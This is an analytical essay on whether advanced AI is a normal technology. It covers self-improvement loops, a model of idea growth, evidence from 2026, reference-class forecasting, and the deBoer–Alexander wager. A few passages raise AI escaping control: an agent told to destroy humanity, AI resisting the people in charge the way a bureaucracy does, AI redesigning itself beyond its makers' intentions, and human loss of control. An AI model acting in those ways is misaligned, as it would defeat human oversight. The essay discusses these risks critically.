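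The two sides also look at different adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace. It points out that doctors began typing treatment plans into ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are governments, armed forces and above all the AI companies themselves, which know how to use new models and can try them without anyone's permission.

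The two sides disagree about which product is the fairest comparison for AI's speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compared generative AI with the personal computer. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas PCs took three years to reach 20 percent. They discounted the difference because PCs were expensive and because most people used AI so little that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The LessWrong critique rejects the PC comparison in favor of smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades.

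The critique is probably right about speed, since a chatbot reaches people through devices and connections they already have. But smartphones also spread very quickly while productivity growth stayed modest, so the comparison with them is awkward for anyone arguing that AI is abnormal. The critique's stronger point is that speed is the wrong test. A transformation could take fifty years and still be unlike any before it, because AI increasingly does the thinking itself instead of helping people think and act, as earlier tools did.

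### Self-improvement, agents and copies

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so a technology that contributes to its own improvement is not new. Dean Ball calls this weak recursion in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Ball, who works at OpenAI, accepts that AI will speed up AI research but opposes letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. An improvement loop that no longer needed people would be new.

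AI companies have been moving in that direction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code when they built the first Claude model, began copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and began using agents to write and edit whole files in 2025. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes what optimists expect next. In their scenario, AI becomes good enough at programming to automate AI research. Within a few months, it generates the data and practice environments for its successors and finds a way for them to learn as efficiently as people do. The new systems then learn other kinds of work from small amounts of real experience, and AI can transform the world less than a year after AI research is automated.

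The weakest step is probably the one from programming to other fields. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out and train on those, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It cannot check a new drug or a housing policy in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly. They doubt that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. They expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives.

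The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be gradual but doesn't find this reassuring. It points out that Mount Everest is continuous too, and you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The dispute is therefore about how steep the curve will be. A simple model of growth can make this question more precise.

Besides improving itself, AI could escape the usual delays by working autonomously. A dynamo does nothing useful until somebody connects it to something, whereas an AI agent can choose its own next step for hours or days. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, the researchers accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks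 for very long periods without getting stuck.

People still decide how much authority to give an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep tight control, since a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth using. According to the LessWrong critique, companies in a race may tolerate mistakes, and some people will give up control on purpose. In 2023, an anonymous developer told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It got no further than posting hostile messages, but a far more capable agent given a similar instruction would be more dangerous.

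The critique also uses chess to question how long human supervision will stay useful. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted contests in which a person and a computer played as a team, and for years these teams beat the best computers. By about 2013, the human partner had nothing to contribute. The comparison works for tasks with a clear measure of success. In much other work, people supervise partly to decide what they want and to take responsibility for the result, and being better at the task doesn't give a machine the authority to do either.

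Slow adoption offers less protection against deliberate harm. In another essay that month, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument that AI will affect jobs slowly therefore doesn't apply to misuse, for which they rely instead on strengthening society's defences. This is a large weakness in the comparison with electricity, and it applies well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

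Copying could increase all of AI's other advantages. It takes decades to raise and educate a scientist, but a company with spare chips can start another copy of a model in minutes. In the newsletter post *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball predicted that each leading AI company's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems that don't need to sleep or eat. The LessWrong critique gives the hypothetical example of a million copies of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, working together at machine speed.

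Anyone can copy ordinary software too, but copies of a map app still only show maps, while copies of an AI that does research could all work on different problems. Each copy would need chips and electricity, however, and they would all share the same blind spots. Even among people, doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of discoveries, partly because some researchers are pursuing the same ones.

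### A model of growth with machine researchers

Economists who study growth often write the number of new ideas per year as

new ideas per year = c × S^λ × A^φ.

- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- A is the stock of ideas that people already have.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as many ideas, and a hundred times as many researchers produce about 16 times as many.
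- φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Old ideas provide tools, but people may also have found the easiest ideas first. If φ is 0.5, researchers with four times as many ideas to draw on find new ones twice as fast.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

As long as people do the research, S depends on how many people there are. A new idea does not create a new researcher, so progress can't feed back on itself very strongly. If the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by λn/(1 − φ) percent a year. With λ at 0.6, φ at 0.5 and n at 1, growth settles at 1.2 percent a year.

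The historical record looks more like steady growth than an explosion. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes an essay by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, who point out that in the world's leading economy the trend growth of output per person has never exceeded 3 percent a year. Steam, electricity and computers did not push it above that rate. This is good evidence about technologies that left research to people, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could do the research, because growth may have been limited by earlier technologies' inability to improve themselves.

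Now suppose machines do the research. New ideas make chips and programs cheaper, so the same budget pays for more machine researchers. The simplest assumption is that S grows in proportion to A. The number of new ideas per year is then proportional to A^(λ + φ), and the growth rate, which is new ideas divided by existing ones, is proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). As ideas accumulate, the growth rate rises if λ + φ is more than 1 and falls if it is less than 1, even though humans no longer limit the research.

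Take λ as 0.6 in both cases, and compare a φ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.2. The sums are 1.1 and 0.8. If the stock of ideas takes ten years to double for the first time, the later doublings look like this:

| Time the stock of ideas takes to double | λ + φ = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | λ + φ = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 10 years | 10 years |
| Second | 9.3 years | 11.5 years |
| Third | 8.7 years | 13.2 years |
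| Sixth | 7.1 years | 20 years |
| Eleventh | 5 years | 40 years |
| Total for the first ten | 75 years | 202 years |

A modest difference in φ determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the first case, the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to only about 150 years. The formula therefore gives infinitely many ideas by then, so it must break down before that.

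The table also shows that acceleration can be gradual. When the sum is 1.1, the doubling time takes 75 years to fall by half. A takeoff within months would need a much higher sum or a much faster start. AI research might have such a start, since better algorithms were halving the compute needed to train a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. If the first doubling took eight months instead of ten years, every figure in the table would shrink fifteenfold.

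Nobody knows the right exponents for AI research, but evidence from the chip industry suggests that φ can be low. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Noah Smith, who published the piece, doubts that the question matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion.

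The formula treats all research effort as one quantity that machines can supply, so it leaves out an important limit, which is that some work cannot be sped up. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and 10 of them are spent on something nobody can hurry, such as waiting for cells to grow. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the other 90 weeks shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 weeks, which is about five times faster overall. If AI does the rest a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 10 weeks. A project can go at most ten times faster if a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, and at most twice as fast if half of it cannot.

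*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls bottlenecks of this sort "structural, not incidental", and criticizes believers in self-improvement for mentioning them and then treating them as secondary. Arithmetic supports this criticism, because the slowest step eventually sets the pace, however strong the loop is.

But people can sometimes change which steps are necessary. A good enough simulation might replace some of the waiting for cells, just as unit drive removed the shafts that had determined how factories were laid out. Even a tenfold limit would allow a century of research in ten years, and no general-purpose technology has done anything like that. So although the bottleneck argument is a strong objection to predictions of an explosion without limit, it is a weak one to the narrower claim that superintelligence would be unlike electricity.

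### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' loss after pretraining, the long first stage of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. In the usual units, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 37 percent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that the model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 percent.

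The loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in 2026, Free Press Journal reports. The acceleration looks real, but it is doubtful how much of it comes from AI improving itself. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The acceleration also looks larger because pretraining had improved little beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining score because OpenAI was getting its improvements from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

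METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside. Ball quotes METR's finding that, as of October, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic had blacked out much of the data in the public version, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

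Even if AI alone had caused the doubling, that would show only that AI can speed up at least half of the work. The maximum speedup could still be twofold or a hundredfold. A better test will come if spending on computing power levels off. Progress should then stay fast if AI is driving the acceleration, and slow down if spending is.

Some forecasters have made predictions without waiting for that test. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz was slightly more cautious, putting the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under half.

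These forecasts deserve some weight, because people with this view of AI have been right about a lot so far. But they add little to the METR findings, since their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Narayanan and Kapoor have published evidence that points the other way. *At a glance* lists their August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is based on two case studies. That is a small number, and models have improved since August. But open-ended research, in which researchers must decide which questions are worth asking, is a harder test than the well-specified tasks that METR measured.

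As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that AI research is getting faster, but little evidence of a self-sustaining loop. AI research may also accelerate for years before medicine or engineering does, because it consists largely of programming and computer experiments, which machines can run day and night. In that case, people could have a superintelligence in a data centre while most of the economy still looked normal.

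### Large models as markets or printing presses

Some scholars think both sides have chosen the wrong comparison. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a *Science* article, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) argue that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies than as intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. When a mine closes and the price of tin rises, for example, factories use less tin, though few of their managers know about the closure. The price condenses what thousands of people know into one number. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into a system that anyone can ask questions.

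On this view, asking whether a model is smarter than a person makes little more sense than asking whether a library is. The useful questions are who controls the summary, what it leaves out and whose work it draws on. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on artificial general intelligence treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress.

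If AI is a social technology, its effects could still be large. Print helped to split the Western church, and markets and bureaucracies have changed how almost everyone lives. Comparing AI to these puts it even further from a gadget than comparing it to electricity does, since a market is not a physical object. The comparison also explains how a system with no wishes of its own can still shift power from some people to others, which the other two views tend to neglect.

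The view fits a chatbot that summarises what people have written much better than it fits the newest systems. Models now learn partly by trying problems and checking the answers, as AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games. A proof that no mathematician had found is hard to describe as a summary of what mathematicians knew. The comparison with prices also fits agents badly, because agents can work towards a goal for days.

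They fit the comparison with bureaucracies better. A large bureaucracy can pursue a goal for decades, outlast its founders and resist the people meant to be in charge. If a superintelligence turned out to be a social technology of that sort, it might still be very hard to control.

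## Whether past gadgets and past hype can predict AI

People can doubt AI's future without deciding whether it resembles a motor, a market or a bureaucracy. They can point to earlier technologies whose promoters made similar promises. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a heavily promoted technology.
2. Most heavily promoted technologies have disappointed the people who believed in them.
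3. So AI will probably disappoint them too.

An argument of this form is reasonable when we know nothing else about the case. If all we know about a restaurant is that it opened last week, the failure rate of new restaurants is the best guide to whether it will survive. But if we also see a queue outside every night, we have to take that into account.

The first premise is clearly true of AI products. DeBoer's *The Rage of the AI Guy* mentions AI binoculars, AI dog bowls and AI toothbrushes. Predictions about AI can be just as extravagant. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026).

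Superintelligence is a more unusual case because some of the people who most expect it are warning against it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. When a forecaster does have something to sell, the incentive to exaggerate is a reason to give the forecast less weight, but it isn't evidence that the product will fail.

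### Failures of promotion and failures of doubt

Examples for the second premise are easy to find. When the inventor Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway scooter in 2001, he said it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. His company sold about 140,000 of them before it stopped production in 2020. Google began selling its Glass spectacles to early users for $1,500 in 2013 and withdrew them from public sale less than two years later.

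deBoer's favourite example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of a human being's DNA. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he remembers a distinguished geneticist telling his high school class in 1998 that the project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years. deBoer calls the actual consequences "notoriously underwhelming".

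That is fair if we judge the project by the promised date. But the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, and laboratories now routinely sequence tumours and new viruses. DNA sequencing is a standard example of an invention of a method of invention. The project and Google Glass both disappointed people, but they belong in different groups because the project delivered something valuable, though later than its promoters had said and in a different form.

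Doubters have made embarrassing predictions too. The astronomer Clifford Stoll had used computer networks for two decades when he mocked the internet's promoters in *Newsweek* in 1995. He did not believe that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. He correctly pointed out that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, but programmers fixed that within a few years. He was also right to doubt that computers would transform schools and make government more democratic.

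In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. He thought most people had nothing to say to each other. He badly misjudged how people would use the internet, but he was closer to right about productivity, whose growth soon slowed again, as Robert Gordon found.

The internet also shows that a technology can succeed even when many of its investors lose money. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and many internet companies disappeared. Much of the fibre-optic cable telephone companies laid during the boom sat unused for years, until people began watching video online and using social media. Someone who correctly predicted the crash in 1999 would still have been wrong to conclude that the internet did not matter.

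We can't tell from lists like these how often promotion fails, because people choose the examples they remember. A few researchers have counted more carefully. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. Albright's panel of experts judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

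In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the technology investor Michael Mullany reviewed the consultancy Gartner's annual lists of emerging technologies, a group closer to heavily promoted products. Of the more than 200 technologies listed, over 50 appeared for one year and never returned. These counts give the second premise some support, but they also suggest that the failure rate depends heavily on the field and on who made the list.

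AI has its own forecasting record. *How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s, and experts did no better than amateurs. More recent forecasts have often underestimated progress instead. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. They expected a score of about 13 percent, but the best model scored 50 percent.

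### Which past cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters base an estimate on. But AI belongs to several, and each leads to a different estimate.

| Reference class | What usually happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted consumer products | Most found few regular users | Another Google Glass |
| Earlier promises of human-level AI | The date passed and forecasters chose a later one | More delay |
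| General-purpose technologies | Decades of slow adoption, then large effects | Another electricity |
| Newly dominant intelligent species | Humans took over most habitats, and many other large animals died out | Loss of human control |

There is no neutral way to choose among these classes. A large class such as promoted products gives a stable failure rate, but its members have little in common apart from their advertising. Dominant species resemble superintelligence in the respect that worries people most, but that class contains roughly one case, too few to calculate a failure rate. Putting AI in that class also assumes that somebody will build a system that outthinks people and acts for itself, which is much of what the two sides are arguing about.

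The classes also apply to different things. Makers of chatbots and AI pins should worry about the first row, the third fits large language models fairly well, and the fourth can only apply to a future system. Sceptics change the subject when they apply a failure rate from the first row to superintelligence, and enthusiasts do the same when they answer doubts about this year's products by describing what a superintelligence could do.

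Even the best technological precedents for AI may be incomplete. Cars changed the world, as Thompson notes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. If AI can redesign itself for purposes its makers never intended, the history of cars will be a poor guide to its limits, although it may still be a good indication of how long people take to rebuild cities or rewrite laws.

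In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, complained that people in these disputes had stretched the phrase "outside view" to cover extrapolating trends, trusting experts, drawing loose analogies and much else. Psychologists introduced the phrase for a method in which a forecaster ignores the details of a project and asks how similar projects turned out. That method has a good record in forecasting research, and people use its reputation to support methods that have not earned it. Kokotajlo advised them to drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

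This advice is useful. A sceptic who says that the outside view counts against AI should be able to name the cases in the reference class and say how many failed. The advice is equally difficult for people who share Kokotajlo's worries, because comparing AI to the rise of humans is an analogy with a single case.

### When a precedent is relevant

Benedict Evans explained in *Not Even Wrong* (2020) why precedent can support either side. People who like a new device point out that sceptics once dismissed aeroplanes as toys, and their opponents can list devices that never became more than toys. Evans compared the Wright brothers' Flyer with the Bell Rocket Belt, a backpack from the early 1960s that lifted its wearer into the air. Both could make only very short flights, so anyone judging by performance alone might have thought them equally promising.

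The Flyer and the Rocket Belt had different limits. The Flyer needed better engines and wings, and within six years Louis Blériot had flown across the English Channel. The Rocket Belt burned nearly a litre of fuel a second and stayed up for 21 seconds. Half an hour in the air would have taken close to two tonnes of fuel, far more than a person can carry. Engineers could calculate this in 1962, without waiting to see whether the product succeeded.

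The philosopher Paul Bartha turned the same idea into a general test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Someone who argues by analogy must first explain how certain features produced the outcome in the known case. They then need a reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no important difference that would break it. Similarities that play no part in this connection do not count, however many there are.

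The Segway plausibly failed because of problems that a better motor or gyroscope would not have solved. It cost about $5,000 and weighed more than 30 kilograms, which made it difficult to carry upstairs. At 20 kilometres an hour it was too fast for the pavement and too slow for the road, and San Francisco banned it from pavements before most residents had seen one. For most trips it was also little better than a bicycle.

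Today's language models have few of these features. New users can try them for free on a phone or laptop they already own, and the models have kept improving at the things people criticised. They could still face some of the Segway's problems in other forms. For example, governments can restrict where companies use AI, and a search engine is a good substitute for many questions. Robots and AI gadgets are much more like the Segway, since customers have to buy hardware and find somewhere to use it.

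The argument from hype depends on promotion, which fails the test. Promotion raised expectations for the Segway, which is why people remember it as a joke and have forgotten hundreds of less publicized failures. But the pavements would have been just as crowded without Kamen's promotion.

deBoer has a better argument than the list of flops, because it concerns causes. In a long footnote to his essay, he describes how language models could disappoint. Free models undercut the companies' prices, good training data runs out, and businesses find that somebody still has to check every output, which cancels much of the saving. Meanwhile lawsuits and regulation raise costs. Each step could happen, and each can be tested against what companies report. One step has already gone wrong, however. He expected the models to remain unable to reason robustly, which is difficult to square with the theorems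 they proved in 2026.

### Combining past cases with new evidence

A failure rate is only a starting point, or prior probability, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far new evidence should move it. Suppose that 2 percent of promoted technologies transform society, and that the evidence we now have about AI is 20 times more likely to appear for a technology that will transform society than for one that won't.

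If 20 of 1,000 promoted technologies transform society, and the evidence turns up for 80 percent of those 20 and 4 percent of the other 980, we will see it in 16 successes and about 39 failures. AI is one of those 55 cases, so its chance of success is 16 out of 55, or about 29 percent. Multiplying the odds is a quicker way to get the same result. The evidence is 20 times as common among successes as among failures, so odds of 2 to 98 become 40 to 98, and 40 ÷ 138 is again about 29 percent.

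The evidence has made success more than fourteen times likelier, but failure is still the better bet. Other starting points lead to very different places:

| Prior probability | Evidence 2 times likelier | 20 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 2% | 4% | 29% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% | 96% |

The 2 percent and the factor of 20 are illustrations, and nobody has measured either. Two people can therefore choose different values and reach opposite conclusions without an arithmetic mistake. The table does show that a low prior cannot settle the matter, because strong enough evidence will overcome it, and that impressive evidence does not make success probable if the prior is low enough.

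Hype is evidence that a technology will fail only if it is more common among failures than among successes. That seems doubtful, because promoters were also loud about railways, radio and the internet. The likelihood ratio for hype is probably close to one, so hype should barely change our estimate of whether a technology will succeed.

People also count the same evidence more than once. One underlying improvement may explain ten high test scores from the same model, so the scores are not ten independent reasons to expect a transformation. Multiplying the odds by 20 for each score would produce near-certainty from what may be a single observation.

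The participants dispute different parts of the calculation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow however well it does in the laboratory, so they give laboratory results a likelihood ratio near one on the question of speed. deBoer thinks the models' abilities are mostly tricks, so he considers the evidence weak even on the size of the effects. But his most distinctive argument is about the prior, which he bases on all of human history.

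### One lifetime in 300,000 years

In 2024 deBoer was irritated by the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claims that AI was about to transform humanity. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he proposed that people should assume they don't live at a privileged time. He adapted the idea from cosmology, where the Copernican principle is the assumption that the Earth has no privileged position in the universe. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer assumed they would last another 50,000. A person who lives to 100 will see a tiny fraction of those 300,000 years, he wrote, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if that lifetime included the most important period.

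He thought it would take extraordinary evidence to show that someone lives at such a time, partly because people naturally tend to think their own era is special. He also argued that progress had slowed sharply since about 1970.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, was one of the people deBoer had criticised by name. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander first corrected deBoer's arithmetic. A hundred years out of 300,000 is 0.033 percent, or one part in 3,000. The correction makes the coincidence ten times less likely, which strengthens deBoer's case if his method is sound.

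Alexander thought the method was unsound. He pointed out that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. By deBoer's reasoning, there was only a tiny chance that this would happen during his lifetime, as it did, yet it isn't surprising that the worst nuclear scare came after the invention of nuclear weapons. The right probability depends on how we expect a type of event to be spread over history, and Alexander described three possibilities.

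| Events spread evenly over | Example | Chance of falling in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People who have ever lived | The birth of the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technological and economic progress | The most important invention so far | About 15% |

The 7 percent is the share of all humans in history who are alive now. deBoer had mentioned this figure himself to correct people who think it is much higher.

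The third estimate uses world output, which was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so two thirds of the total increase has come in his lifetime. Alexander thought this exaggerated the importance of the present, because an extra ten bushels of corn meant far more to the first farmers than to a modern one. He preferred a logarithmic measure, on which every tripling counts equally. If output has grown about 240-fold over all of history, the tripling in deBoer's lifetime is log 3 ÷ log 240, or 20 percent of the growth. He repeated the calculation with total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, and got about 15 percent, which he took as his best guess.

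Alexander then moved from the most important invention to a "singularity", using the economist Robin Hanson's definition of it as a change in the economy as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since there have been two such changes, each with a 15 percent chance, he estimated a chance of about 30 percent that another will happen within one lifetime. As a check, he noted that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.

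His estimate for the end of the world was much more tentative. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all humans would have been alive to see it, so living in the last generation would not be an absurd coincidence. But he was unsure whether 7 percent was also the chance that the world will end in our lifetimes, because trillions more people might still be born.

Alexander was right that calendar time is the wrong measure for inventions. But his 30 percent estimate is fragile, because it rests on only two cases and assumes that revolutions arrive at a steady rate per unit of growth, which is not obvious. The Industrial Revolution also caused most of the growth that he used to weight recent centuries more heavily, so the method partly assumes that one revolution makes another more likely. That may be true, but it needs an argument. The estimate also covers any change on the scale of industrialisation,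 so the chance of superintelligence in particular must be lower unless every such change would involve superintelligence.

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer replied that Alexander's scheme would have given somebody in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much reason to feel special. He also pressed his point about stagnation. An American moved from 1910 to 1960 would find electric light, plumbing and cars in most homes, while one moved from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of things they already knew. About fifteen years passed between the first iPhone and the iPhone 14, about as long as between Sputnik and the last Moon landing. He asked why anyone should expect progress to explode if it has already slowed that much.

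The slowdown is a good objection to simply extending a steep curve into the future. It is weaker against Alexander, whose 15 percent came from productivity figures that already include the slowdown. The point about earlier generations seems to work against deBoer. People in the 1910s who thought they lived in extraordinary times were right, by his own account, because the century from 1870 to 1970 changed human life more than any other. By his original reasoning, the chance of living through any of it was very small. If important centuries come close together, living just after one makes it more likely that we are near another.

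Both men agree that evidence could override the prior. In Alexander's example, a newborn should assume a 0.05 percent chance of being in Los Angeles until it sees the Hollywood sign out of the window. The next question is what evidence about AI would be strong enough to override the prior.

### What deBoer wants to see

DeBoer looks for a change that anybody could see. He writes that within a quarter-century of cars becoming a mass product, people only had to walk outside to notice what cars had done. Someone on a hill at night could see that the town below had electricity. He asks AI's promoters to show him such a change instead of predicting one. He adds that a film from 2015 and one from 2025 look as if they were shot in the same world.

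deBoer's demand is reasonable, and it guards against forecasts with no date by which they can be checked. But his own examples took a long time to become visible. Electric light needed decades to reach even half of American homes, so for years an observer on most hills would have seen none. ChatGPT had been out for four years in November 2026, and deBoer accepts that it is early. Some changes also can't be seen from a hill, such as the proof of a theorem or the discovery of a flaw in an encryption method.

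In February 2026 he replaced the demand with something more precise, his three-year bet on a normal economy, which he offered to Alexander for $5,000. He chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, according to Kling, whereas people can endlessly redefine terms such as "the Singularity". Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a prediction market where people bet play money, lists all 17 conditions. On February 14, 2029, every one of them must hold for deBoer to win. These are the main ones:

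| Measure | deBoer's condition |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 18 percent or lower |
| Economic output, after inflation | Between 30 percent below and 35 percent above the February 2026 level |
| Labour productivity | Growth of no more than 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over three years |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60 percent below and 225 percent above the February 2026 level |
| Any single occupational category | Has not lost half its jobs |
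| Professional and business services | Has not lost more than 35 percent of its jobs |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | Have not lost more than 45 percent of their jobs |
| Income share of the richest 1 percent | Below 35 percent |

The limits are very wide. Output could grow by 10 percent a year, several times its usual rate, and deBoer would still win. Several people on Manifold complained that the economy could change enormously without breaking any of the conditions. A commenter under Kling's post, evidently deBoer, defended the unemployment limit by saying he did not want to lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic, which had pushed the rate to about 15 percent only a few years earlier.

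Having 17 conditions works against him, however. If each had a 97 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be 0.97^17, or about 60 percent. Manifold also gave him about a 60 percent chance in February, and Kling's estimate was about the same. But the conditions are far from independent, since a single upheaval could break several at once.

The weakest condition is the one about occupations, because "category" could mean a broad group, such as all office work, or a narrow one, such as interpreters and translators. Manifold users who bet on the conditions separately put this one at 71 percent in April and the productivity condition at 78 percent. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, zeshen sides with deBoer on every condition except this one but also expects AI to keep beating tests faster than optimists predict,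 so it is possible to agree with deBoer about the economy without agreeing with him about the technology.

Alexander declined the three-year version. Precariat Musings quotes him as saying that his median date for artificial general intelligence was "more like early 2030s" and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN Digest, deBoer took this as evidence of bad faith. He accused AI's promoters of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged.

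That charge doesn't fit Alexander very well. In June, Alexander (2026) defined general intelligence in *My AI Opinions* as the ability to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Someone with those beliefs should refuse an even-odds bet on upheaval by early 2029 but could sensibly accept one for 2036. The wager would have been a much better test of Suleyman, whose deadline for most white-collar tasks falls in 2027.

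### Where the indicators stand

None of the headline figures is close to deBoer's limits. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, and employment in professional and business services changed little that month, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. Productivity would have to grow by an average of more than 6 percent a year to break the three-year limit.

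The share index has moved even less relative to its limits. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026) gives a closing value of about 7,401 for the S&P 500. The index had ranged from about 6,317 to 7,845 during 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Optimismus in New York* (2026). By early December it was therefore somewhere between 6 percent below and 17 percent above its level on the day of the bet, whatever that level was.

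There are some signs of change below those limits. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Workers' share of output fell to 53 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Both are consistent with machines doing more of the work. But the faster growth began before ChatGPT existed, and the workers' share had been falling for decades, so AI can't fully explain either.

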